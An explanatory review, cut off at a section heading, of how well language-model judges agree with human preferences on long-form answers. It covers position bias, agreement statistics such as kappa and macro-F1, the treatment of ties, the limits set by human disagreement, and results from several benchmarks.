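# Agreement between language-model judges and human preferences on long-form answers, and the effect of in-context examples and model size

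## How a language model grades a long answer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, compare or rank answers that people or other models have written. Developers use them mainly for open-ended questions, which have no answer key and would otherwise need paid human readers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired subject experts to compare pairs of answers. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and 260 judgements cost $845. By contrast, AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard from 2023, makes 805 comparisons in under three minutes for less than $10, according to Wolfe in *Using LLMs for Evaluation*.

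Using a language model to save on human grading is worthwhile only if its verdicts match the ones people would have given. Researchers usually check this against human preference labels, which show which of two answers a person (or most of several people) judged better. Agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge's choice matches the label.

### What counts as long

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) defines a long-form question as one that expresses a single information need and requires a detailed, multi-sentence answer, such as an explanation, a chain of reasoning or a description of a process. The definition depends on what the question demands rather than on length alone, because the same question can have a correct answer of one line or of ten paragraphs. It excludes questions that bundle several loosely related sub-questions, requests for personal advice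 or opinion, and anything that a single fact, a yes or no, a bare formula, a piece of code or a poem would satisfy. "Why do people go bald on top and not at the sides?" therefore qualifies, while "Which restaurant should I try?" is excluded as a request for personal advice. Some cases are still unclear. Five annotators sorting questions by this definition reached 0.55 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though the questions in that round were deliberately hard.

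Studies of judges generally define long-form answers more broadly, as any open-ended answer of at least several sentences with no single correct wording, including stories and research reports. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the length of answers in seven existing tests of judges. They counted in tokens, the word fragments that models process (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). Answers averaged 194 tokens in MT-Bench, a test from 2023, and 446 in JudgeBench, the highest average of the seven. In their own collection, LongJudgeBench, answers average 9,250 tokens, and the scientific surveys in it average almost 29,000. A reader of a document that size has to check whether its sections contradict one another and whether it covers the subtopics in enough depth, which is rarely necessary for a 150-word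 reply.

### Why word overlap failed

Before LLM judges, the standard automatic score was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer written by a person. ROUGE suits summaries but is unreliable for explanations, because two good answers to "What causes traffic?" may share few words.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that ROUGE is a poor measure of long answers, using questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A dummy system that only repeated the question five times scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest shared word sequence, while two real question-answering systems scored 16.1 and 18.5. Human-written answers scored 21.2 and the researchers' own system 24.4, yet volunteers comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's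 14%. Xu and colleagues later tested ROUGE against human preferences in five sets of comparisons. It gave the preferred answer the higher score between 43% and 58% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Choosing the longer answer matched experts' preferences 68% of the time, compared with 58% for ROUGE.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the full judge prompts and some awkward cases. In one case, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. Both answers have seven bullet points, and they overlap on business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining.

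A script builds a single prompt containing the instructions, then the question, then the two answers, labeled A and B. The instructions tell the judge, here GPT-4, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. The judge must first write a short explanation and then give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie, in a fixed format so that another script can find it in the text.

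Evaluators can expand the prompt with a rubric (a written list of criteria that the judge must apply), a reference answer (a trusted answer for comparison), or cases that someone has already graded. Rubrics and reference answers raise agreement on some tasks but not on others. The default prompt in this example includes none of the three.

When the GPT-3.5 answer was shown first, GPT-4 wrote that it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics, citing dress code and language, and chose it. When the script swapped the answers, GPT-4 gave the same reasons for choosing the Vicuna answer, this time citing the use of titles and the avoidance of eye contact. Both explanations mention details that are in the answers, so a person reading only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

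This is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and it is the reason for the second run. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders and otherwise record a tie, so the Japan comparison is a tie. Chen and colleagues instead average the scores from both runs, while *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports accuracy from one random order per pair. Using one order takes half as many runs, but the order may then affect an individual verdict.

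The judge writes its explanation before its verdict because a model generates text from left to right, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Wolfe also recommends this order. This order may not suit weak judges. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used two modest judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, to score answers during the training of other models. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons, and the advantage was largest with the smaller judge. They tentatively suggest that a poor critique makes the verdict worse.

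### Pairwise, pointwise and listwise

The Japan case is an example of pairwise judging, in which the model compares two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, the model scores a single answer, often from 1 to 10. In listwise judging, it compares several answers at once and ranks them or picks the best.

The choice between pairwise, pointwise and listwise judging depends partly on how many model calls each needs. If six systems each answer 80 questions, comparing every pair of answers takes 15 calls per question, or 1,200 in all, and 2,400 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Pointwise judging takes 480 calls. But Zheng and colleagues point out that pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge model changes. Listwise judging needs few calls but very long prompts. LongJudgeBench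 has four surveys for each survey topic, which at their average length total about 115,000 tokens, not counting instructions.

Pointwise judging often goes with a rubric. In the set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe as common, the judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion and *z* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. For example, a medical answer might be graded on criteria worth 5 (names the right drug), 3 (gives the dose) and −2 (recommends something unsafe). An answer that names the right drug, omits the dose and includes unsafe advice scores (5 − 2) / (5 + 3), or 0.375.

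Researchers can compare results from the three protocols by converting scores and rankings into pairwise preferences. If one answer scores 8 and another 6, or one ranks above the other, that counts as a preference for the higher one, and they can check it against a human label.

### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that researchers widely tried as a judge, and the first results were poor. According to Wolfe, a study that appeared within ten days of the release found that GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly more than 50% of the time, although only the people could declare a tie. Vicuna's developers then used GPT-4 to grade their chatbot and drew criticism for it. Several of them later wrote the MT-Bench paper, which tested the practice properly.

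MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of a larger sample of votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Zheng and colleagues summarized the results as "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans.

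Many people came to take LLM judges seriously because of that figure, and it is still usually quoted without an explanation of how it was measured. It leaves out ties, including every case where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped, which left 859 of 1,343 first-turn votes. With ties counted, agreement was 66%, against 63% between humans and 33% for random guessing. Agreement also rose with the gap between the competing models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, which are easy to judge.

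The 2023 MT-Bench votes were on short chat replies, but later work has applied the result to much longer answers. *PublicAgent* (2025), for example, describes a system that analyses public data and writes reports, and it cites MT-Bench to justify having a model grade those reports. The 2023 votes provide no evidence about answers nearly fifty times as long as the chat replies.

### Graded examples and larger judges

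When a judge disagrees with people too often, developers commonly either add examples to its prompt or replace it with a larger model.

In-context examples, also called few-shot demonstrations, are graded cases placed in the judge's prompt before the case it must decide. A pairwise example contains a question, two answers and the correct verdict, sometimes with an explanation. The examples don't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they affect only that prompt. A judge given instructions but no graded examples is called a zero-shot judge. Wolfe gives the usual rationale for examples, that they show the judge how scores are normally distributed and so help to calibrate its own. MT-Bench included a small trial with three examples, which made GPT-4's verdicts more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped but made the calls four times as expensive. The cost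 rises quickly with longer answers. Three pairwise examples of LongJudgeBench's average length would add about 55,000 tokens to every prompt.

People use "larger" for three different changes to a model. It can mean more parameters, as in going from a 20-billion-parameter model to a 120-billion-parameter one of the same family. It can mean a newer model, which may differ in its training data and methods as well as its size. Outsiders often can't separate these two changes in commercial models, because companies tend not to publish parameter counts. Or it can mean more reasoning, where the model generates a long passage of intermediate text before its verdict, which requires no change in size. Swapping GPT-4o-mini for GPT-5.2 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but Chen and colleagues did so by running Qwen3-32B as a judge with its thinking mode on and again with it off.

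### What depends on the verdicts

Public leaderboards now rely on LLM judges for part of their scores. Artificial Analysis' index of model ability gives 15% of its weight to a coding test that combines automatic checks with a judge applying a rubric, and another 5% to model-graded answers about long PDF documents, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An earlier version of the index had Gemini 3 Pro compare documents and spreadsheets in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the top two scores as 1428 for GPT-5.2 and 1399 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the usual Elo scale, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so a judge with a slight preference for one model's style could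 have reversed the order.

Companies also use judges to decide which version of a product to ship and which of its answers need a second look. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 52% of surveyed teams running AI agents used LLM judges and 74% used human checks. The teams interviewed in depth had experts review the answers the judge graded with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes researchers using models in place of human annotators in medicine, psychology and social science, with no standard procedure for showing that the substitution is justified.

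When a judge is used to train another model, the model in training writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Besides agreement, the scoring scale matters. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 10 led to better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the scores were not consistently more accurate when checked against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Finer scores separate answers that would get the same true-or-false verdict, and the algorithm learns nothing from a batch of answers with identical scores.

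## How agreement is calculated, and the limit set by human disagreement

Researchers report agreement between judges and people in several ways, and the same verdicts can look strong on one measure and weak on another. The simplest measure is accuracy, the plain share of verdicts that match. Some of those matches are luck, since a coin toss would match half of the labels in a two-way choice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

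$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k h_k\, j_k$$

Here *p_o* is the accuracy and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. *p_e* is the sum of *h* × *j* over all categories, where *h* is the share of human labels in a category and *j* is the share of the judge's verdicts in that category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two long answers with citations and vote for the better one. SciArena-Eval, a test for judges, consists of 2,000 pairs of answers drawn from these votes. The most accurate judge, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, matched the human vote 65.1% of the time. Because people preferred answer A in exactly half of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 however often the judge picks A,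 and kappa is (0.651 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.30.

Accuracy is more misleading when one label is much more common than the others. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) checks a judge that decides whether a transcript supports each fact in a meeting summary. The judge answered yes for about 79% of facts, so a rater who always said yes would agree with it 79% of the time but have a kappa of zero. The human check therefore used equal numbers of facts that the judge had marked yes and no. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares LLM judges with one another. In one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna and Command A agreed on 90.7% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.40. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on only 83.7% but had a higher kappa, 0.49. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 84% for the first pair and 68% for the second.

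On graded scales, unweighted kappa treats a near miss as harshly as a complete reversal. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings. Two human annotators in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave the same code to 76% of 100 cases, for a kappa of 0.56 unweighted but 0.81 with quadratic weights. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched experts exactly on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale and came within one level on 98.5%.

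Correlation is an even more lenient measure. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a comparison with the kappa between humans, which averaged 0.80.

### What to do with ties

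People often find two long answers equally good, or equally bad. Of the 20,832 votes that Zhao and colleagues collected, 1,746 were for a tie and 587 were for both answers being bad, 11% in all. SciArena-Eval drops these votes and requires the judge to name a winner. LFQA-E, a benchmark of long-form answers, keeps ties as a third outcome. LongJudgeBench counts a verdict as correct only if it matches the human label exactly, while LitReview Arena, which covers literature reviews, gives half credit.

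With three outcomes, accuracy can hide a judge's failure on ties because they are relatively rare. Three-way macro-F1 gives each outcome the same weight. It starts from precision (of the judge's verdicts for an outcome, the share that are right) and recall (of the human labels for that outcome, the share that the judge finds). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

$$F_k = \frac{2M_k}{H_k + J_k}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{F_A + F_B + F_{\text{tie}}}{3}$$

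*M* is the number of comparisons in which the judge and the person both chose the outcome, *H* is how often people chose it, and *J* is how often the judge did.

An invented example shows how much agreement scores can differ between rules. People label 100 pairs of answers, preferring A in 45, preferring B in 45 and calling 10 a tie. The first judge never declares a tie, and it picks the answer people preferred in 72 of the 90 pairs where they had a preference. The second judge declares a tie when its confidence is low. In the same 90 pairs, it picks the preferred answer 64 times, the other answer 10 times and a tie 16 times. It also declares a tie in 6 of the 10 pairs that people called ties. Neither judge favours A or B.

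| Rule | Bold judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pairs that people called a tie | 80% | 71% |
| Drop pairs that either people or the judge called a tie | 80% | 86% |
| Exact match on three outcomes | 72% | 70% |
| Half credit when only one side says tie | 77% | 80% |
| Three-way macro-F1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The bold judge scores higher on exact match and when only the human ties are dropped, and lower on every other measure. The effect is about as large on real data. Counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement on MT-Bench from 85% to 66%. If o3 kept its 65.1% agreement across all of SciArena's decided votes and never declared a tie, it would score about 58% on exact match over the whole collection and about 63% with half credit for ties.

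*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 84.9% on MT-Bench with ties excluded, but a kappa of only 0.51. If the labels were evenly split, 84.9% accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.70, so either the labels were uneven or the kappa includes ties that the accuracy leaves out.

### Ranking systems with a weak judge

Many users of LLM judges don't care about any single verdict. They want to know which system writes better answers, and for that they look at system-level correlation. They rank the systems by how often each one wins according to people, rank them again according to the judge, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's formula:

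$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of systems, and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. With five systems, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, and swapping the top and bottom systems gives −0.6. The result depends on which systems are compared, because systems that range from very weak to very strong are easy to rank.

A judge that is often wrong about individual pairs can still rank systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 70% of pairs, and the judge is right 65% of the time, with its errors falling at random. X then wins 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35, or 56% of the judge's comparisons. X's lead shrinks from 40 points to 12, but X stays ahead as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The smaller lead takes more comparisons to detect. About 20 human votes would distinguish a 70% win rate from an even contest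 at the usual 95% level, while a 56% win rate would require about 260 verdicts from the judge.

Errors that favour one system can distort a ranking more than random errors do. Suppose the judge favours Y's style, so that it is always right when people prefer Y but right only half the time when they prefer X. Its accuracy is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5, again 65%, but X now wins only 35% of comparisons and the ranking reverses. More comparisons would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Item-level accuracy can't distinguish this judge from the one with random errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of judges from different providers, found that the order of the systems depended on which model did the judging.

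### How much agreement is possible

If experts often disagree with one another, even an excellent judge will contradict many of their votes. To measure how often experts disagree, Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions in each of four fields and had a second expert with a similar research background vote on the same pairs of answers. They also asked experts to vote again, at least two weeks later, on pairs they had already judged. The table gives both sets of results, with weighted kappas, and a ceiling derived below.

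| Field | Two experts agree | Kappa | Same expert agrees with earlier vote | Kappa | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 82% | 0.76 | 94% | 0.91 | 90% |
| Healthcare | 87% | 0.82 | 91% | 0.89 | 93% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 78% | 0.70 | 96% | 0.94 | 87% |
| Engineering | 82% | 0.75 | 93% | 0.91 | 90% |
| Average | 82% | 0.76 | 94% | 0.91 | 90% |

The ceiling comes from a simple model. Assume that every pair has a latent majority view, meaning the answer that most qualified experts would prefer. Each expert matches it with probability *a*, and the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree when both match the majority view or both miss it, so their agreement *h* is:

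$$h = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}$$

With *h* at 0.82, *a* is 0.90, so a perfect judge, which always gave the majority view, would match one expert's vote 90% of the time. A judge that finds the majority view with probability *q* matches a single vote with probability *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). Setting this to o3's agreement rate of 0.651 gives a *q* of about 0.69. By this calculation, o3 found the experts' majority view in about 69% of pairs, and noise in the labels accounts for only about four of the 35 points between its score and a perfect one.

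This calculation assumes, among other things, that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that 64% of pairs are so clear that all experts agree, and that experts choose at random on the rest. Two experts would still agree 82% of the time, but even a perfect judge would match a single expert at most 82% of the time. Any mix of easy and hard pairs falls between these two cases, so the ceiling is somewhere from 82% to 90%. In the second case, o3 would be right on about 74% of the clear pairs, still well short of the experts.

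The model also assumes that each comparison has two possible outcomes, but SciArena's figure of 82% agreement between experts may cover more. With two equally likely outcomes, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.64, but SciArena reports 0.76. The most likely explanation is that the experts could also vote for a tie or for "both bad". In that case, experts who both picked a winner may have agreed more than 82% of the time. If they agreed 90% of the time, the ceiling would rise to 95%, but the estimate for o3 would fall only from 69% to 67%.

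Independence is harder to check. Two experts from the same subfield may share tastes that other readers lack, which raises their agreement without bringing either closer to a wider majority. The judge's errors must also be independent of the experts' errors. The 10% error rate that the model implies has a little outside support. *SciArena* reports that three of its authors reviewed 133 votes from ordinary users of the site and called 9% wrong and another 17% defensible but ambiguous. However, they were assessing votes already cast, which would pass this test more easily than a comparison with fresh votes.

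The repeat votes suggest that much of the disagreement isn't due to carelessness. If experts differed only because of random slips, one expert voting twice would contradict himself as often as two experts contradict each other. But experts repeated their own votes 94% of the time. Those in the humanities and social sciences agreed least with one another but were the most consistent with themselves. Some experts may have remembered their earlier votes, but stable differences in taste are a more plausible explanation. A judge without information about the individual voter cannot predict these differences. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* argues that some items have several reasonable ratings, so there is no single correct view to recover, and forcing raters to choose one rating hides this.

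A judge can score answers consistently and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average. The nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the judge's low correlation with them. Both judges were weak and the answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so these results are only weak evidence about current judges.

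### Agreement between people is not the ceiling

The rate at which two people agree is the upper limit for a judge only if, on every pair of answers, people either all prefer the same one or split evenly. Some researchers treat it as the limit, as *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* does. But if every pair is equally difficult, and two experts agree 82% of the time, a judge could agree with an expert up to 90% of the time.

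A judge can also appear to beat people because it is compared with a majority vote, while people are compared with each other. When three experts vote and each is right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. A judge exactly as good as one expert would match that majority in 88% of pairs, while two experts would match each other in only 82%. The six-point advantage is entirely due to the majority label being more accurate. *The Culture Within* (2026) shows a difference of this kind. Its two judges, a Gemma and a Qwen model, matched about 86% of individual human labels and 90% of three-person majorities, but only 20 responses had three labels, so the 90% is 18 out of 20.

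*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing judges with individual people. Five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, had an average correlation of 0.42 with individual raters on the quality of answers about culture, which was 88% of the correlation between raters. On two rubrics that were more subjective, this ratio was 58% and 66%.

Judgements of persuasiveness are at the other extreme from SciArena. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) asked 288 people to compare arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged 10 of 50 pairs, and two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56% of the time. The formula gives an *a* of 0.67, so even a perfect judge would match one participant at most about 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini matched the majority vote on 72% of pairs. This can exceed 67% because each pair had about 58 votes, enough to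 remove most of the noise from the majority. The same judge would match a single participant about 58% of the time.

SciArena's experts agreed unusually often. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement in 20 datasets with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, and allows for several raters and missing labels. Alpha was 0.28 for MultiPref, a collection of preferences between model-written replies, and below 0.2 for every dataset of preferences between generated images, videos or speech.

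### The alternative annotator test

Even with a ceiling set by human disagreement, it is unclear how high a judge must score before it can stand in for a person. Calderon and colleagues propose a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does.

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
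2. The analyst leaves one person out. On each item, the judge's score is the share of the remaining people whose label it matches, and the left-out person gets a score in the same way.
3. The analyst counts the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as well as the judge. Items with equal scores count for both.
4. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost, and the suggested values are 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
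5. The analyst repeats this for every person and adjusts the results with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits false positives when someone runs several related tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

For example, suppose three people vote A, A and B on a pair, and the judge picks A. When the B voter is left out, the judge matches both remaining people and the B voter matches neither, so the judge is ahead. When one of the A voters is left out, the judge and that voter each match one of the other two, so the item counts for both.

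Because of the allowance, a judge can pass without being better than a person. With enough items, it could trail every expert by almost 20 points and still pass. Failing doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person either. None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried in January 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on MT-Bench with a zero-shot prompt. Yet GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 66% of the time. The items had only about two expert labels each, so the "remaining people" were often one person. Disagreement between experts also makes a significant result harder to reach.

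To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's shares from step 3 over all the people and call the result the average advantage probability. Equal scores count in the judge's favor, which raises this figure. Bamberger and colleagues report 0.841 for GPT-5-mini on the plastics arguments, but on a two-way choice with raters this noisy, a coin toss would score about 0.66. It would agree with the left-out person half the time, giving equal scores, and side with the majority against that person in another 16% of cases.

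### When few items have several labels

The alternative annotator test works best when the same people label every item, which is rare outside small studies. Visitors to a voting site judge only a few pairs each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed the original test, designed AltRA-Test for this situation. It needs at least three labels per item, but different people can label different items.

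A program draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. It calculates the labels' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It repeats this for hundreds of samples. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of them, the replacement lowers alpha by less than 10% of the human disagreement (1 − human alpha). On MultiPref, human alpha is 0.28, so alpha can fall by about 0.07 and has to stay above about 0.21 with the judge included. It averaged 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.12 with Llama-3.1-8B.

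In simulations where Omar and colleagues knew the correct labels, 88% of judges that were better than the simulated people passed the test with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of judges that were worse passed. On real data, 18 models made 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Of these, 71 passed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 95 passed when each judge used the prompt that worked best for it. The higher count is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a borderline judge several chances to pass.

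The test becomes unreliable when people barely agree. The allowance grows with their disagreement, and in the simulations judges that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above, which excludes the plastics arguments, where it was 0.118.

Many validation studies don't have three labels for enough items. *The Culture Within* has three labels for only 20 responses. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), only about a quarter of conversations had even two expert ratings. *Auto-Features* (2026), on features in car adverts, compares a model with people on 1,301 tasks, but only 108 had labels from two people. It appropriately concludes only that the model is as reliable as one additional human annotator.

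With so few items labelled by more than one rater, the ceiling is uncertain. If two raters agree on 82% of 108 items, the 95% range for their true agreement is roughly 75% to 89%, and the implied ceiling could be from 85% to 94%. SciArena's 400 doubly labelled pairs narrow that to about 88% to 92%. However, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, for some two-way comparisons and a large enough budget, labelling new items is better than relabelling old ones. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label for most items and several for a random subset. The items with one label measure the judge's agreement with individual people, and those with several show how high that agreement could go.

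*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing the human-labelled items at random and tuning the judge's prompt on different ones, because otherwise the judge is partly tested on cases it was adjusted to fit. It also treats a judge as too poor to be worth combining with human labels if the squared correlation between its scores and those labels is below 0.2. Tiwari's judges fall below this threshold, at 0.08 and 0.12. So would o3 on SciArena-Eval, at about 0.09, assuming it chose A and B equally often.

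## How closely judges match people on long answers

Seven studies published since 2023 compare automatic judges with people on long answers. Six report how often the judge and the people made the same choice. In each of these, the best judge's headline agreement rate is between 61% and 70%, well below the 80% usually quoted from MT-Bench. The seventh reports correlations that range from weak to fairly strong depending on the questions.

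### Reddit answers and forum votes

The 2023 study by Xu and colleagues is the usual starting point, although none of its results come from a model prompted to act as a judge. The team collected questions posted in late 2021 on two Reddit forums, "Explain Like I'm Five" and "AskHistorians". Experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. Each pair contained a highly upvoted answer and either an answer with fewer votes or one from GPT-3. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 80% of the time.

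The best automatic method, a small version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on thousands of human preferences, agreed with people on 69% of the 129 test pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 77%, so the model may be no better than always picking the longer answer, which scored 68%. On four sets of comparisons from earlier studies, the same model scored only 51% to 60%.

Later models have not done much better on this data. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) ran six prompted judges on the 2023 expert judgements, and a revised version of the paper includes GPT-5. GPT-4o matched the experts 70.0% of the time, GPT-5 68.9%, and the highest scorer, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 74.2%. Picking the longer answer matched them 68% of the time in the original test, so there is no sign that GPT-5 improved on that rule. The comparison is only approximate, because the original test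 used 129 pairs and Fan and colleagues count 260 examples.

*LFQA-HP-1M*, from February 2026, is far larger. Jahan and colleagues combined existing datasets into 1.3 million comparisons covering 300,000 questions, then drew a sample of 5,074 comparisons for training and testing. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where labels are inferred from votes. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset treats the later comment as the preferred answer, because it had less time to collect votes. This is a reasonable guess, but a voter may have read only one of the two answers. The rest comes from Chatbot Arena users and from comparisons that Xu and colleagues compiled.

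GPT-4o matched these labels 69.4% of the time, Llama-4-Scout 68.4% and Gemini-2.5-flash 68.3%. Each judge saw every pair three times, and its majority verdict counted. Jahan and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that predicts the preferred answer from differences between the two answers' scores on nine qualities:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k)}}$$

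Here *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B on a quality, and *w* is that quality's fitted weight (any constant term is left out). Coherence had the largest weight, 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. The formula scored 68.3%, level with the judges.

That result is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it appears, because language models supplied several of the nine scores, including those for coherence and completeness, so the formula is partly an LLM judge itself. Its weights were also fitted to labels of the same kind as those in the test, whereas the three judges were given no examples. The comparison does suggest that a model's overall verdict adds little to a weighted sum of scores on separate qualities, at least for predicting labels like these.

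The size of the test set is unclear. Jahan and colleagues say it is 15% of the sample, which would be about 761 comparisons, but elsewhere they give 1,416. The error counts they list for the three judges imply about 1,365. Even with 1,416 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the scores of the three judges and the formula are too close to rank.

### Exam answers chosen to be close

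Fan and colleagues designed their test, LFQA-E, to be difficult. Its Chinese questions come from university-entrance practice papers and postgraduate entrance exams, in files that nobody had posted online. Its English questions are recent ones from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the team picked student answers with similar marks or Reddit answers with similar vote counts, and added answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, two models of comparable strength. Ten annotators with relevant backgrounds compared the answers in pairs, with two annotators per pair. They used a reference answer that experts had checked, and could declare a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.65. The paper reports 7,323 comparisons in its abstract but 7,649 in its conclusion.

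Although the judges saw the reference answer, GPT-5 matched the human label on only 64.8% of English comparisons and 60.1% of Chinese ones, an average of 62.5%. The average was 60.9% for o1-mini and 57.5% for GPT-4o. Three people with doctorates scored between 73% and 80% on the same test.

Ties account for part of the gap. GPT-4o was the best of seven judges at recognizing them but found only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones. When Fan and colleagues removed the pairs that people had called ties, GPT-4o's average rose to 63.9% and o1-mini's to 65.8%. Results also varied by subject. On the Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct matched the annotators 65% of the time in medicine but only 45% in psychology.

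Some low scores in LFQA-E have little to do with judgement. When Fan and colleagues lowered the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's output) from 1 to 0, DeepSeek-R1's score on the English questions fell from 59.6% to 2.7%. Random guessing among three options would be right about a third of the time, so most outputs can't have contained a usable verdict. Anyone comparing published scores for judges needs to know how many verdicts were missing.

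### When simple metrics win

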